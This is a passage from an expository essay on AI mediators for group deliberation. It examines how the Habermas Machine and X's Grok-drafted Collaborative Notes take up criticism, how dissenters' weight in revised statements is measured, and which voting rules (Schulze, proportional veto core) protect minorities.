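None of the others could have spoken up for Ewan. As far as Carys knows, the fifth member had doubts about political education and the statement has dealt with them. Dev's approval may even have made the sentence less likely to be revised. Yet anyone who compared Ewan's opinion with the statement would see the error in a few seconds.

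Letting members read one another's opinions without names would give Carys that chance. It would add four short texts to everyone's reading, and members would lose a little privacy, since people who know one another can often tell who wrote a distinctive opinion. Both drawbacks seem small in a group of five strangers, but in a group of 1,000 nobody could read everything.

### Proposals for catching more errors

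Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose a visual display of what the reward model predicts about each member, so that members could examine the predictions during the deliberation and correct any that were wrong. They also suggest that the system could ask a member a clarifying question when its predictions of that person's preferences were very uncertain. Their paper does not report a trial of either feature in the Habermas Machine.

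Both ideas could help the model interpret people whose writing it handles poorly, but they would do less for Ewan. The reward model might correctly predict that he would rank the revised statement last. He would then have nothing to correct, and nothing would prompt the system to question him. His problem is a false sentence in the statement, which an accurate prediction of his vote does not remove. To help him, the display would have to show what each draft claims about a member's view next to what the member wrote. He would also have to look at it, which he may not do, since he has already left one box empty.

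If members can correct a display, they can also do so strategically. The Habermas Machine is built on the assumption that people are sincere, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that some may learn to manipulate the result. A member could "correct" an accurate prediction to make a compromise look less acceptable than it was. The other members would have no way of knowing, for the same reason that they could not detect the false claim about Ewan.

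The researchers' other proposals do not depend on the misrepresented member. They suggest training a language model to criticise texts and help people check them. They cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which this kind of assistance helped people find more flaws, though in summaries rather than group statements. A critic that had read all the opinions could check every sentence of a group statement and report that nothing Ewan wrote supports "we would all". It could also count how many people were on each side, which no member can do. But a critic built on the same model as the mediator might misread an opinion in the same way, and a person would need to see the opinions to confirm its report.

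For very large groups, Tessler, Evans and colleagues recommend hierarchical aggregation. A thousand residents would divide into 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would look for agreement among the statements of ten tables at a time, producing ten new statements, and then combine those into a final one. Participants could inspect all 111 statements. A resident whose concern was missing from the final statement could look for where it disappeared.

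However, the same limit on detection would apply at each level. Members of one table could check how the next statement treated their own table, but they would have to read the other tables' statements to judge its balance, and those statements might already be wrong. If one person at each of 100 tables held the same view, every table's statement could omit it, and the view would be lost at the first stage even though 100 people held it. Early work on summarising whole books showed that a model could build a long summary from shorter ones. In the parliamentary study, summarising in stages changed the effect of speaking order, but the direction of the change varied by model. Tessler, Evans and colleagues present the hierarchical version as a direction for research and say it needs testing in real settings.

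## Which criticisms the model acts on

Once a member has pointed out an error, the result depends on what the model does with the critique. Uptake means whether, and how fully, a critique changes the next version of the text. Members' preference for revised statements does not measure uptake. Measuring it requires comparing each critique with the text before and after revision.

### Four outcomes for one critique

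In the invented group that discussed votes at 16, Ewan left the comment box empty, although the statement falsely claimed that "we would all" support the change if schools taught politics properly. Suppose he had written this:

> I would not support votes at 16 however well schools taught politics. The law treats people as adults at 18, and voting should go with everything else.

Full adoption would correct the claim and give his reason:

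> Four of us would support votes at 16 if schools taught every pupil how politics works. One of us would not, because the law treats people as adults at 18 and the voting age should match.

Partial adoption might produce this:

> Most of us would support votes at 16 if schools taught every pupil how politics works.

The sentence is now true and no longer attributes to Ewan a view he rejects. But it leaves out his argument, so a minister would not learn why anyone in the group opposed the change.

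The model could also make a token acknowledgement:

> We would all support votes at 16 if schools taught every pupil how politics works, although some members have concerns.

The false claim survives here. A reader learns that somebody is unhappy and would probably guess that the worry is about the lessons. But the text changed in response to Ewan, so someone counting carelessly would record a success.

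The last possibility is silence, where the sentence stays as it was.

The model is sometimes right not to act on a criticism. If Ewan had demanded that the text say the whole group opposed votes at 16, doing what he asked would have misrepresented the other four. A member can ask the model to report their own view correctly, or to state that view as the group's. The model can do the first whatever the others think, but the second only if they agree. In a divided group, an uptake rate of 100% would therefore be a bad sign.

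It is also easy to credit a change to the wrong member. The model might have changed "we would all" because Carys complained too, or for a reason unrelated to the critiques. Tessler and colleagues ran an experiment that withheld critiques from one version of the Habermas Machine, but it compared whole sets of critiques, so it cannot link a particular change to a particular member.

### How X revises a fact-check

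Some of the most detailed evidence on which criticisms a model acts on comes from a system with a different purpose. On the social network X, volunteers write short Community Notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate the notes. In February 2026, X began testing Collaborative Notes, which its chatbot Grok drafts and volunteers help improve. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes X as saying that the system reviews contributors' input and then decides whether a new version is "a meaningful improvement".

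X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Its algorithm models each rating as

rating ≈ μ + i_rater + i_note + f_rater × f_note

where μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_rater is how generous the rater tends to be, and the two *f* terms represent viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. If only people at one end of the political range like a note, the product of the *f* terms accounts for their approval and i_note stays low. The helpfulness score is i_note. As *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) explains, a note needs very broad appeal to score highly.

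*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle, which begins when a top writer, a volunteer with a strong record of helpful notes, requests a note on a post. Grok reads the post, the replies, any images or video and any existing notes, then writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that look like spam, are not in English, are oddly written or seem inaccurate, and Grok can try again up to ten times. Contributors then rate the published draft as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and may add a written suggestion. The algorithm scores the note only after it has at least five ratings.

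Before revising a note, the system checks whether the story has changed, whether any suggestions belong in the note, and whether the proposed version differs meaningfully from the current one. It suppresses minor or redundant updates. The standard for revision also depends on the note's status. It is very high for a note that contributors have found helpful, unless the note turns out to be inaccurate. The system replaces an unhelpful note more readily. A note's status locks after two weeks without changes.

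Contributors to X's Collaborative Notes receive a notification when a note changes and can check whether the system adopted their suggestion and why, according to Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026). Earlier versions stay visible, as Semana's *Red social X implementa novedad con las notas colaborativas* reports. Members of a Habermas Machine group receive no such account of their critiques. However, X's explanations may not show why the model that wrote the new note made the change. X's public code contains a prompt for a model to read the old note, the new note and one suggestion, and give a verdict with a reason. If the notifications use this output, the reason is an interpretation of the two finished notes.

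The two restrictions on updates suit a fact-check because readers need a stable text and volunteers have limited time to rate new versions. But they could do harm in a group statement, because a high bar for changing a popular text makes it harder for dissenters in a divided group to get it revised.

A filter against minor changes could also remove important corrections. Replacing "we would all" with "most of us would" barely alters a text, but it is the correction Ewan needs most. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe such a filter in the Community Writer, a separate AI note writer that X's team runs. A model lists the differences between the original and the revision. Additions should introduce new claims, improve the sources or strengthen the argument, and deletions should make the note more concise,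 focused or correct. The filter then adjusts the model's score for how similar the two texts are. Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer drafted revisions for 35,993 posts and submitted them for only 3.8%, though other filters also rejected some.

### What contributors asked for and what changed

De and colleagues collected every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026. The data contain 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, and 211,850 ratings and suggestions, of which only about 5% were written suggestions.

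Two of the researchers read 100 suggestions and developed a taxonomy that classifies each one by its intent, the evidence it offers, and how easily someone could act on it. GPT-5.5 then labelled the full set. The researchers compared its labels with their own on another 100 suggestions using Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Its scores against the two human readers were 0.78 and 0.85 for intent, and lower for ease of action, at 0.64 and 0.61.

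Apart from a few suggestions that made no sense, there were seven kinds of intent:

| What the suggestion does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges a claim in the note | The full clip shows that the speaker meant something else | 40.1% |
| Comments on policy or on whether a note is needed | "Note not needed" | 21.4% |
| Asks for context | Explain how net worth differs from cash | 15.7% |
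| Criticises a source | Wikipedia is not reliable enough | 7.3% |
| Makes a value judgement | The note is defending a terrible person | 6.7% |
| Objects to the use of AI | Notes are for the community, not a bot | 4.8% |
| Asks for changes in wording or format | Put the sources on a new line | 4.1% |

Nearly half of the suggestions (48.8%) contained nothing that anyone could verify. Many of the comments were objections that no note was needed. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that this was also the criticism volunteers made most often of AI-written notes in general. A revision cannot easily satisfy someone who thinks no note is needed, just as a better draft would not satisfy a group member who opposes issuing any statement.

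To judge uptake, De and colleagues used the prompt from X's code. They gave Grok 4.20 the old note, the new note and a suggestion, and asked whether the new note incorporated the suggestion. The model could answer "yes", "partially" or "no". The prompt instructs it to answer "yes" or "partially" only if the note changed in a way specifically called for in the suggestion, and to answer "no" when in doubt.

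De and colleagues report uptake for 7,004 suggestions. The system incorporated 37.7% of those that criticised a source, 31.3% of those about wording or format, 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of value judgements. They also list challenges to a claim and requests for context among the types it incorporated most often. Suggestions with little to act on were more than twice as likely to fail as highly actionable ones.

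Even a contributor who pointed out a bad source usually saw no resulting change. Some of those complaints were presumably wrong or contradicted by others, and the study does not assess which suggestions should have been adopted, so the rate of 37.7% could reflect careful selection or a failure to act on valid criticism.

The measure also has weaknesses. Grok wrote the notes, and a version of Grok judged whether they had improved in the way people asked. The researchers checked the intent labels against human readers but report no such check for uptake. The reported rates also combine full and partial adoption, and there is no separate category for a token acknowledgement. If a contributor disputed a date and the new note added that "some users question the timing", Grok might have answered either "partially" or "no". Grok was also instructed to answer "no" when in doubt, which makes it less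 likely to count changes prompted by vague suggestions. An angry remark might prompt a gentler tone, but Grok would probably not count the change because the remark did not specifically request it.

Counting the suggestions a system says it accepted may not be a more reliable way to measure uptake. The Columbia Journalism Review found that Grok accepted 70% of human suggestions on Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia it writes. When Lawfare returned to the same pages, many edits that the site had once listed as accepted were listed as rejected. PPC Land attributes this to a mass rewrite in March 2026, which seems to have broken the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to. In several cases, the text contained the change that was listed as rejected. Measuring uptake therefore requires comparing the texts as well as reading the log.

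### Whether acting on suggestions improved the notes

The final versions of collaborative notes scored significantly higher for helpfulness than the first versions. The best versions also scored significantly higher, but this is less informative because a note's best version can never score lower than its first. Notes that went through seven or more versions improved more than those with two or three, although individual notes often got worse before they got better.

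De and colleagues conclude that human feedback drives the improvement, but some of it could come from which notes get replaced. The system is more likely to replace notes with poor ratings, and some of those notes will have scored badly because unsympathetic people happened to rate them first. Their scores would tend to rise on a second rating even if the text stayed the same. The raters also changed between versions. Only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version of a note returned to rate the second, and that share was 21.7% by the fifth version.

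The researchers then used a regression to estimate which suggestions helped most. They looked only at revisions that had incorporated at least one suggestion and had a helpfulness score both before and after. There were 285, or about 3% of the roughly 8,500 revisions in the data. In simplified form, the model was

change in score = a + Σ b_k · x_k + c · (score before) + d · (number of suggestions)

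Each x_k is 1 if the revision incorporated a suggestion of type *k* and 0 otherwise, so b_k estimates how much more a revision gained with that type of suggestion than an otherwise similar revision without it. The full model also included whether the suggestions were actionable and whether they were verifiable, and neither made a clear difference.

The coefficient (b) was 0.085 for challenges to a claim, 0.086 for comments on policy, and 0.081 for comments on wording and format. There were too few revisions to separate the three, although the researchers highlight the first and describe such suggestions as having the greatest impact. It is safer to conclude that revisions gained more when they took up either a challenge to the main claim or a request to tidy the text, by about the same amount in each case. The result for policy comments may come from a few unusual cases or from mistaken labels,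 because it is hard to see how a revised note could incorporate the comment that no note is needed.

Criticism of sources, which the system incorporated relatively often, had a positive but statistically insignificant coefficient. Requests for context did no better. The suggestions a model acts on most readily are therefore not necessarily the ones raters think improve the text most.

The coefficient for the earlier score, *c*, was −0.67, so a note that started 0.1 lower gained about 0.067 more, other things being equal. De and colleagues take this to mean that weaker notes had more room to improve, but the same pattern would appear if some earlier scores were low by chance and then recovered.

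The results leave out value judgements because the researchers removed types that occurred in fewer than 20 of the revisions, and the system had incorporated hardly any value judgements. If these made up the same share of the 7,004 suggestions as of the whole set, their uptake rate of 1.2% amounts to about six cases. The study can show that the system rarely incorporated value judgements, but not whether incorporating more of them would have made the notes better or worse.

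A second regression examined who made the suggestions. Revisions gained 0.037 more if they incorporated a suggestion from someone who rated collaborative notes more often than the median contributor, and 0.034 less if they incorporated one from someone with an extreme political viewpoint. De and colleagues write that challenges to a claim helped most when they came from active contributors, but they report the effects of challenges and of contributor activity from separate regressions, which do not test the combination.

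Despite these gains, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of notes written by people alone and 14.1% of notes written by AI alone. Collaborative notes also took longer to reach any verdict. A shortage of ratings explains much of the gap in helpful status, so the gap does not by itself show that the feedback made the notes worse. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI-written notes and 23 for human-written ones. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for helpful status at ten ratings, so at least half of the collaborative notes had too few to reach it, regardless of their quality.

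Collaborative notes also mostly dealt with different posts from ordinary notes. On 76.5% of the posts that received a collaborative note, no human or AI had proposed an ordinary one. These posts may have been harder to check or less interesting to volunteers. X's team still called the collaborative feature a pilot in September 2026 and excluded it from the team's evaluation of AI-written notes.

De and colleagues recommend bringing in newer contributors and relaxing the expectation that people will write suggestions. The launch rules made it difficult to involve newer contributors. Roboin reports that contributors could suggest a change only if they had a Writing Impact of at least 2, a score based on how often others had found their notes helpful. People who rated collaborative notes were more experienced than those who rated other notes, averaging 936 ratings each against 252, and were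 more politically polarised.

### From fact-checks to group statements

Ewan's critique corrects a factual error (he does not support the change on any terms) and makes a value judgement (voting should go with the other rights of adulthood). If a mediator treated these as Grok treated suggestions about notes, it might correct the error but would almost certainly ignore the value judgement. That would be a serious fault in deliberation, because groups that discuss public policy often agree on the facts and disagree about what matters. A dissenter in such a group has little to contribute if the mediator ignores their values.

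The 1.2% rate is nevertheless a poor forecast for group statements. The study's category includes insults and remarks unrelated to the post, as well as moral and political opinions. A mediator should ignore the insults. More importantly, a group statement exists to report contributors' opinions, which have no place in a fact-check. "Voting should begin at 18" is a value judgement, but the model can confirm from what Ewan wrote that "one of us thinks voting should begin at 18" is a fact about the group. A mediator that recognised this could treat many value judgements as requests for accurate reporting.

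Small groups have other advantages too. The researchers recruited the Habermas Machine's participants and asked all of them for critiques, so the feedback did not come only from volunteers with strong views. The same five people judge the initial and revised statements. The model also has only five critiques to address, whereas a popular note may attract dozens of contradictory suggestions.

When contributors to a note disagree about a date, Grok can look it up. No source can settle whether adulthood should determine the right to vote, so a mediator needs another way to decide how much space to give each side's reasons. The Habermas Machine uses a simulated election, which can work against dissenters. A draft that gives Ewan's view a full sentence may lose to one that gives it half a sentence if the other four participants prefer the shorter version.

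De and colleagues also suggest that X could choose which suggestions to incorporate based on which kinds have raised helpfulness in the past. This seems sensible for fact-checks, but in deliberation it could shut out the people the critique round is supposed to protect. Suggestions from contributors with extreme viewpoints brought smaller gains in broad approval, and a system that learned from a similar pattern would discount critiques from group members with outlying views, even when those critiques were accurate.

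DeepMind's published data would allow a direct test of which criticisms the model acts on. Researchers could sort the critiques into reports of an error, new facts and value judgements, and note which came from dissenters. Human readers with access to all five opinions could then grade each critique as fully adopted, partly adopted, acknowledged or ignored. The researchers would also have to generate revisions with one member's critique removed and compare them with revisions based on all five critiques, to find out which changes would have happened anyway. They would need several revisions of each kind, because a language model can write different statements from the same material.

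## How much weight revised statements give to dissenters

Ewan, the lone opponent of votes at 16, could get the false claim about him corrected and still have little influence on the rest of the statement. The claim that a critique round "protects dissenters" can mean that the text mentions their view, that their view shifts the position the text takes, or that they can block a text they reject. Whether they can block it depends on the voting rule. Anyone who has the members' opinions can check the text to see whether it mentions the dissenters' view and whether that view shifted its position.

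### Mentioning a view and moving towards it

Suppose Ewan's group received this revision:

> Four of us support votes at 16, because sixteen-year-olds can work and pay tax. One of us does not, because the law treats people as adults at 18 and the voting age should match.

It mentions Ewan's view and gives his reason, but the majority's position is as firm as it would have been without him. A different revision might do the opposite:

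> Votes at 16 may be worth trying in local elections before anyone decides about general elections.

This text has moved towards Ewan. But a minister who read it would not learn that anybody objected, let alone why.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for models to represent minority viewpoints faithfully even when they combine opinions into a majority position. Only the first revision does this. Zhu and colleagues' "representativeness" score is also closer to mention than to shift, since it rates how well a summary captures the meaning of one person's opinion. The first revision could score well for Ewan even though most of the group still supports the change he opposes.

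There is little direct evidence on whether the Habermas Machine's revised statements mention dissenters more. Outside raters saw no difference between the machine and human mediators in including the minority's view, but they were judging first drafts, and the main article reports no such ratings for revisions. The article's central finding about dissenters is that the text's position shifts. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes the machine as incorporating minority critiques and so "ensuring that dissenting voices were mentioned", but an analysis of positions can't establish that dissenters were mentioned.

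### How the analysis turns texts into positions

Tessler and colleagues used a sentence encoder to convert the members' opinions and the group statements into vectors, which are lists of numbers (768 for each text). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each question, they also encoded two short sentences on opposite sides, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes" and its negation.

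The line that joins the "no" vector to the "yes" vector is the position axis. To project a text onto this axis is to find the point on the line nearest to the text's own vector. If the "no" sentence scores 0 and the "yes" sentence scores 1, the position score is

score = (v_text − v_no) · (v_yes − v_no) / |v_yes − v_no|²

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. With two numbers in place of 768, let "no" be (1, 1), "yes" be (4, 5) and a group statement be (2, 4). Subtracting "no" from the other two gives (3, 4) for the axis and (1, 3) for the statement. The top of the fraction is 1 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 15, the bottom is 3² + 4² = 25, and the statement scores 0.6, a little on the "yes" side of the middle.

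The researchers then modelled each group statement's score, *g*, as a weighted mix of the scores of the members' opinions, *o*:

g ≈ w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w₅o₅

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The minority weight is the sum of the dissenters' weights. The researchers identified dissenters by whether their ratings before the discussion were above or below neutral.

Suppose the opinions on votes at 16 score 0.80 for Amina, 0.75 for Ben, 0.70 for Carys, 0.55 for Dev and 0.20 for Ewan. The four supporters average 0.70. If they share their part of the weight equally, Ewan's weight is the distance the statement has moved from their average towards him, divided by the whole distance between them:

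W = (0.70 − g) / (0.70 − 0.20)

An initial statement that scores 0.60 gives Ewan a weight of 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20, which is an equal share in a group of five. A revised statement that scores 0.55 gives him 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30.

The assumption of equal sharing matters because one score cannot determine five weights. A statement that scores 0.55 could also copy Dev's opinion and take nothing from Ewan's. A revision that took up Dev's condition about political education might therefore look like a concession to Ewan. To address this, Tessler and colleagues estimated the weights by regression across many groups, separately for each kind of split, such as one dissenter in five or two in five, and averaged the results.

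### What the weights were

Dissenters made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight in the initial statements was 0.29, so those statements represented them in proportion to their numbers. In the revised statements, their weight rose to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03, which implies a 95% range of roughly 0.30 to 0.42.

Revision moved statements modestly toward the minority's position, but they stayed much closer to the majority's. The average statement stood 29% of the way from the majority's position to the minority's before revision and 36% of the way after.

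The evidence that revised statements give dissenters more than their share is fairly good. Tessler and colleagues report a t-value of 2.64, which fits a comparison of the revised weight, 0.36, with the dissenters' 29% share. But the effect of a critique round is the rise in weight from the initial statement to the revised one, and the initial weight is also an estimate. If both weights had standard errors of about 0.03 and their errors were unrelated, the rise of 0.07 would have a standard error of about 0.04 and would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The errors are probably related, since both statements come from the same groups, so comparing each revised statement with its own predecessor could be considerably more precise, but the main article does not report such a test.

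### Why the statements might have moved

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority's view. This is plausible, because even a proportional draft is much closer to the views of four members of Ewan's group than to his.

However, the analysis compares the statements with members' original opinions, not with their critiques. It can show that revised statements are closer to what dissenters first wrote, but it is an inference that the model made this change in response to dissenters' critiques. The article's summary page makes the stronger claim that the machine "demonstrably" incorporated minority critiques.

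Revision could also have raised the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36 simply by making every statement more moderate. Tessler and colleagues found that position scores became more of a compromise at each stage, from opinions to initial statements to revised ones. A statement midway between the two camps gives the minority a weight of 0.50 however few dissenters there are, and the observed increase is only a third of the way to that midpoint. A model that responded to every critique with "there are good arguments on both sides" could produce this increase without giving dissenters special attention.

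Groups that agreed from the start offer a way to test the authors' explanation. In the three main cohorts, 803 of 1,047 discussions began with some disagreement, and the other 244 had no dissenters to influence the text. If the revised statements from those 244 also moved towards the middle of the axis, general moderation would explain at least part of the shift in the divided groups. If they did not move, the authors' explanation would be stronger.

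Caveats could have a similar effect. A revised statement on the retirement age might oppose the rise as firmly as before, then add that the group recognises the cost of pensions, the shrinking workforce and the burden on younger taxpayers. The encoder produces one vector for the whole text, so extra sentences in the other side's vocabulary may pull the score towards that side even though the statement's position hasn't changed. The article adjusts for length when it reports which statements members preferred, but reports no such adjustment for the minority weight.

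Dissenters may also have supplied more of the text that the model worked from. Satisfied members have little to write at the critique stage, as when Ruth and Tom reported that they were happy with the draft, while a dissenter may write at length. The model would then be responding to the amount of criticism as much as to its content, which is a cruder version of the authors' explanation. Researchers could test this by checking whether minority weight rises with the length of dissenters' critiques.

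The experiment that withheld critiques from one version of the machine could also help explain why revised statements give dissenters extra weight. If only the version that received critiques did this, something in the critiques caused the shift. The main article reports which statements the experiment's participants preferred but not how much weight those statements gave to minorities.

Tessler and colleagues address the worry that the text might simply swing from the majority's side to the minority's. They point out that members preferred the revised statements, which suggests that the machine was finding common ground. The preference only partly supports this. Suppose the overall rate of about 66% applied to divided groups, and every dissenter (29% of members) preferred the revision. The other 37 percentage points would have to come from the majority, who make up 71% of members, so about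 52% of the majority would have preferred it, as one would expect if they hardly cared which statement was chosen. The overall preference does make it unlikely that the revisions pleased dissenters by making the statements much worse for everyone else. Separate preference rates for dissenters and the majority would show how much the revised statements appealed to each group.

### What a position score leaves out

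The position scores for members' own opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings people gave before the discussion, so the scores account for about 41% of the variation in the ratings (0.64 squared). Some of the remaining variation arises because a seven-point rating only roughly records what somebody thinks. But with a correlation of this size, the encoder will misplace many individual opinions.

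Suppose Ewan writes warmly about young people who work before explaining why they should not vote, and the encoder places him at 0.40 instead of 0.20. The initial statement at 0.60 then appears to give him a weight of 0.33, and the revised one at 0.55 a weight of 0.50. Both estimates are badly wrong, but the weight still rises. Because both calculations use the same opinion scores, such errors distort the size of the increase more than its direction.

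Errors in scoring the statements are more troublesome, because they can produce a false increase. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020) found that older measures of text similarity were often poor at separating opinions for and against the same thing. Sometimes the two sides did use different vocabulary. In a set of opinions about trade unions, 60% of the claims on the opposing side had "collective bargaining" as their subject, and none on the supporting side did. A group statement that supported unions but used the opponents' phrase might be scored as more opposed than it was. Tessler and colleagues used a newer encoder and measured only the direction from "no" to "yes", which should reduce this problem, but with a correlation of 0.64 it could still occur.

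The projection discards most information about people's reasons. In the two-number example, a text at (4, 2.5) scores 0.6, the same as the statement at (2, 4), although the two are half as far apart as the "yes" and "no" sentences. The difference between them lies off the axis, in what the researchers call the residual. Ewan's argument about adulthood is likely there too. A revised statement could give him a weight of 0.30 by proposing a trial in local elections, an idea he never raised, while leaving out everything he wrote. *Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, argues more broadly that methods that average people's preferences can ignore why people disagree.

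The axis also can't represent a solution that changes the question. If Ruth and Colin agreed to raise the retirement age but exempt physical jobs, the encoder would still have to place their agreement between yes and no. Tessler and colleagues found that 96% of group statements scored within the range of their members' opinions. This is reassuring about extreme statements, but it doesn't distinguish a thoughtful synthesis from a noncommittal statement in the middle. In their later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the measure "imperfect" for a similar reason, since common ground often comes from new framings, and they ask for better measures.

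The original article acknowledges that other encoders and sentence pairs could define a different axis. *Habermas Machine*, a forum post about the system, calls this kind of analysis "pretty ad hoc" but adds that finding ways to demonstrate neutrality is important. Both points seem right. Anyone can inspect the method and repeat it on the published texts, whereas most claims about a mediator's fairness can't be checked this way.

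### What an average can hide

A group of five can have one dissenter or two. If 11 of 20 groups have a lone dissenter and nine have a pair, the average minority is 29%, as in the experiments. If revision raised the weight of lone dissenters from 0.20 to 0.27 and that of pairs from 0.40 to 0.47, the average weight would be 0.36. It would also be 0.36 if lone dissenters stayed at 0.20 and pairs rose to about 0.56. That second pattern is extreme, since two people would outweigh the other three, but milder versions are quite possible because a pair can raise the same objection twice and needs only one more vote for its preferred draft to win a head-to-head comparison.

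The analysis could detect such a difference because the researchers ran the regression separately for each split before averaging. The main article reports only the average and refers readers to its supplement for details. For anyone in Ewan's position, the figure for one dissenter in five matters more than the average.

Even that figure would be an average over groups. An average weight of 0.27 for ten lone dissenters could mean that five have a weight of 0.54 and five have none. The article presents its results as evidence that the machine avoids a "tyranny of the majority", but dissenters' influence in some groups does not help a person whom the majority has overruled in another. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the influence of minorities on the machine's statements is an empirical finding that "only holds on average".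 They want a guarantee for every group, which would have to come from the voting rule.

Another option is to score a statement by its least satisfied member. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, represent each member by a language model that has that member's opinion, for example in its prompt. They then ask how probable each member's model finds the statement, piece by piece:

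score of a statement = the lowest, over all members, of Σ log(probability of the next piece of text)

The method searches for the statement whose lowest score among the members is as high as possible. By this standard, a statement that four members love and the fifth rejects does worse than one that all five find tolerable. In tests on scenarios from the Habermas Machine, the search produced statements with a better worst case than the Habermas Machine's approach did.

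The search targets the worst case directly, so it can be expected to do well there. But the score depends on how well a model can stand in for a person, and Ewan might not sign a statement that sounds like something he would write. Longer statements also tend to score lower, because each piece of text adds a logarithm that is zero or negative. This could discourage the extra sentence that a dissenter needs. Still, reporting each group's lowest weight or lowest endorsement next to the average would make someone like Ewan much harder to overlook.

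### Whether dissenters should get more than their share

Dissenters make up 29% of the members but have a weight of 0.36, so each dissenter's opinion counts about 1.4 times as much as each majority member's. Whether that is fair depends partly on what the statement is for.

The case for proportional weight rests on political equality. It is hard to tell Amina that her opinion counts for less than Ewan's because more people share it. A statement that leans towards the minority may also mislead readers. If a minister uses it to judge where the group stands, extra weight for Ewan makes support for votes at 16 look weaker than it is. Tessler, Evans and colleagues think that the candidate statements should ideally mirror the group's balance of views on average, though single candidates may lean either way.

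There is also a good case for giving dissenters more weight. A group statement is supposed to be acceptable to all members, and the majority usually starts with a text it likes. A concession that four people mind only a little may lead the fifth to accept the statement. An argument also doesn't need more space because more people hold it. If four members give the same reason, one sentence can state it for all of them, and Ewan's different reason needs a sentence too. A text that explained both properly might give him far more than a fifth of its words without treating anyone unfairly.

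Someone could equally argue that dissenters should get less than their share. A group deciding whether to lower the voting age has to choose yes or no, so a vote of four to one would give the minority no weight in the decision. Most people accept this in elections. On this view, a compromise statement can be worse than one that takes a clear position, because it may recommend something that nobody wants.

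These arguments conflict less when mentioning the dissenters' views is treated separately from shifting the statement's position toward them. A statement that reports a group's opinion should give the numbers and fully explain the dissenters' reasons, but its main position need not move. "Four of us support votes at 16 and one does not" is fair to both sides whatever it scores on the axis. Giving dissenters extra weight is easier to defend when the members are drafting a text they must all follow, such as the rules of a shared house. The Habermas Machine's statements are meant to express common ground, so some extra weight seems defensible, provided readers do not mistake the statements for a measure of how opinion divides.

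The figure of 0.36 was a by-product of training the machine to write statements that people rate highly, not a deliberate choice about how much weight dissenters should get. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that designers could amplify minority voices on purpose by changing the rule that combines members' rankings. Organisers would then have to decide how much to amplify them and defend that decision to the majority. Members who learn that objecting earns weight may also exaggerate their objections.

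## Voting rules that guarantee dissenters some influence

The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave dissenters more weight than their share of the group, but only on average. In any one group, the model may respond to a critique by writing a draft that suits the dissenters, but the group may then vote for a different draft. Some researchers therefore want to guarantee dissenters influence in every group, by changing either how the group chooses between drafts or how the model writes them.

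### How a majority can choose the minority's last choice

Suppose the group that discussed votes at 16 has written its critiques, and the model has produced four revised candidates:

- A: Lower the voting age to 16 at the next general election.
- B: Lower it once every school teaches pupils how politics works.
- C: Try votes at 16 in local elections before deciding about general elections.
- D: Keep the voting age at 18 and teach politics better in schools.

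The members rank them as follows:

| Member | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina, Ben and Carys | A | B | C | D |
| Dev | B | C | D | A |
| Ewan | D | C | B | A |

The model has responded well to criticism, since draft B meets Dev's condition, draft D supports Ewan's position and draft C is a compromise. But draft A still wins, because Amina, Ben and Carys prefer it to each of the others, so it wins every pairing by three votes to two. The Habermas Machine counts rankings with the Schulze method, which also considers chains of victories. These can't change the result here, because a chain from another draft to A would have to end with a draft that beats A, and none does.

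Dev and Ewan's critiques could not change this result as long as the other three put A first. The two can use their critiques to add options to the ballot, but not to persuade the other members, because only the model reads them. B might not even reach the ballot, because if the reward model predicts these rankings correctly, A also beats B in the simulated election that decides which drafts the members see.

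Chooi and colleagues call the Schulze method inherently majoritarian because it lets even a slight majority override a minority's preferences.

### The proportional veto core

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed an alternative in 1981, which gives every group of voters the power to exclude some options. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) sums up the principle: a given fraction of the voters should be able to veto the same fraction of the candidates. With *n* voters and *m* candidates, a coalition of *k* voters can veto

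v = ⌈m · k / n⌉ − 1

candidates, where the brackets mean rounding up. A coalition blocks a candidate if all its members prefer the same *m* − *v* other candidates to it. The candidates that no coalition can block form the proportional veto core.

In the example, Dev and Ewan are two of the five voters, and 4 × 2 / 5 is 1.6, which rounds up to 2. Subtracting 1 leaves them one veto. Both prefer B, C and D to A, so they block A. They do not need to agree about anything else. Dev, unlike Ewan, would support votes at 16 on the right terms.

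The majority has vetoes too. Amina, Ben and Carys can exclude two candidates, and because all three prefer A and B to C and D, they exclude C and D. That leaves only B, the majority's second choice. Ewan ranked B third, so the rule has protected him from his worst outcome without giving him a good one.

Whether this is the right result depends on what the group is choosing. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, discuss a similar case in which 60 of 100 people rank *a* first and the other 40 rank it last. If the options are presidential candidates, there is a good case for *a*, because 60% of the public would constantly challenge anyone else. If the options are meeting times, choosing *a* would leave the hall nearly half empty. A statement of common ground seems closer to the meeting example, since it fails at its purpose if 40% of the group rejects it.

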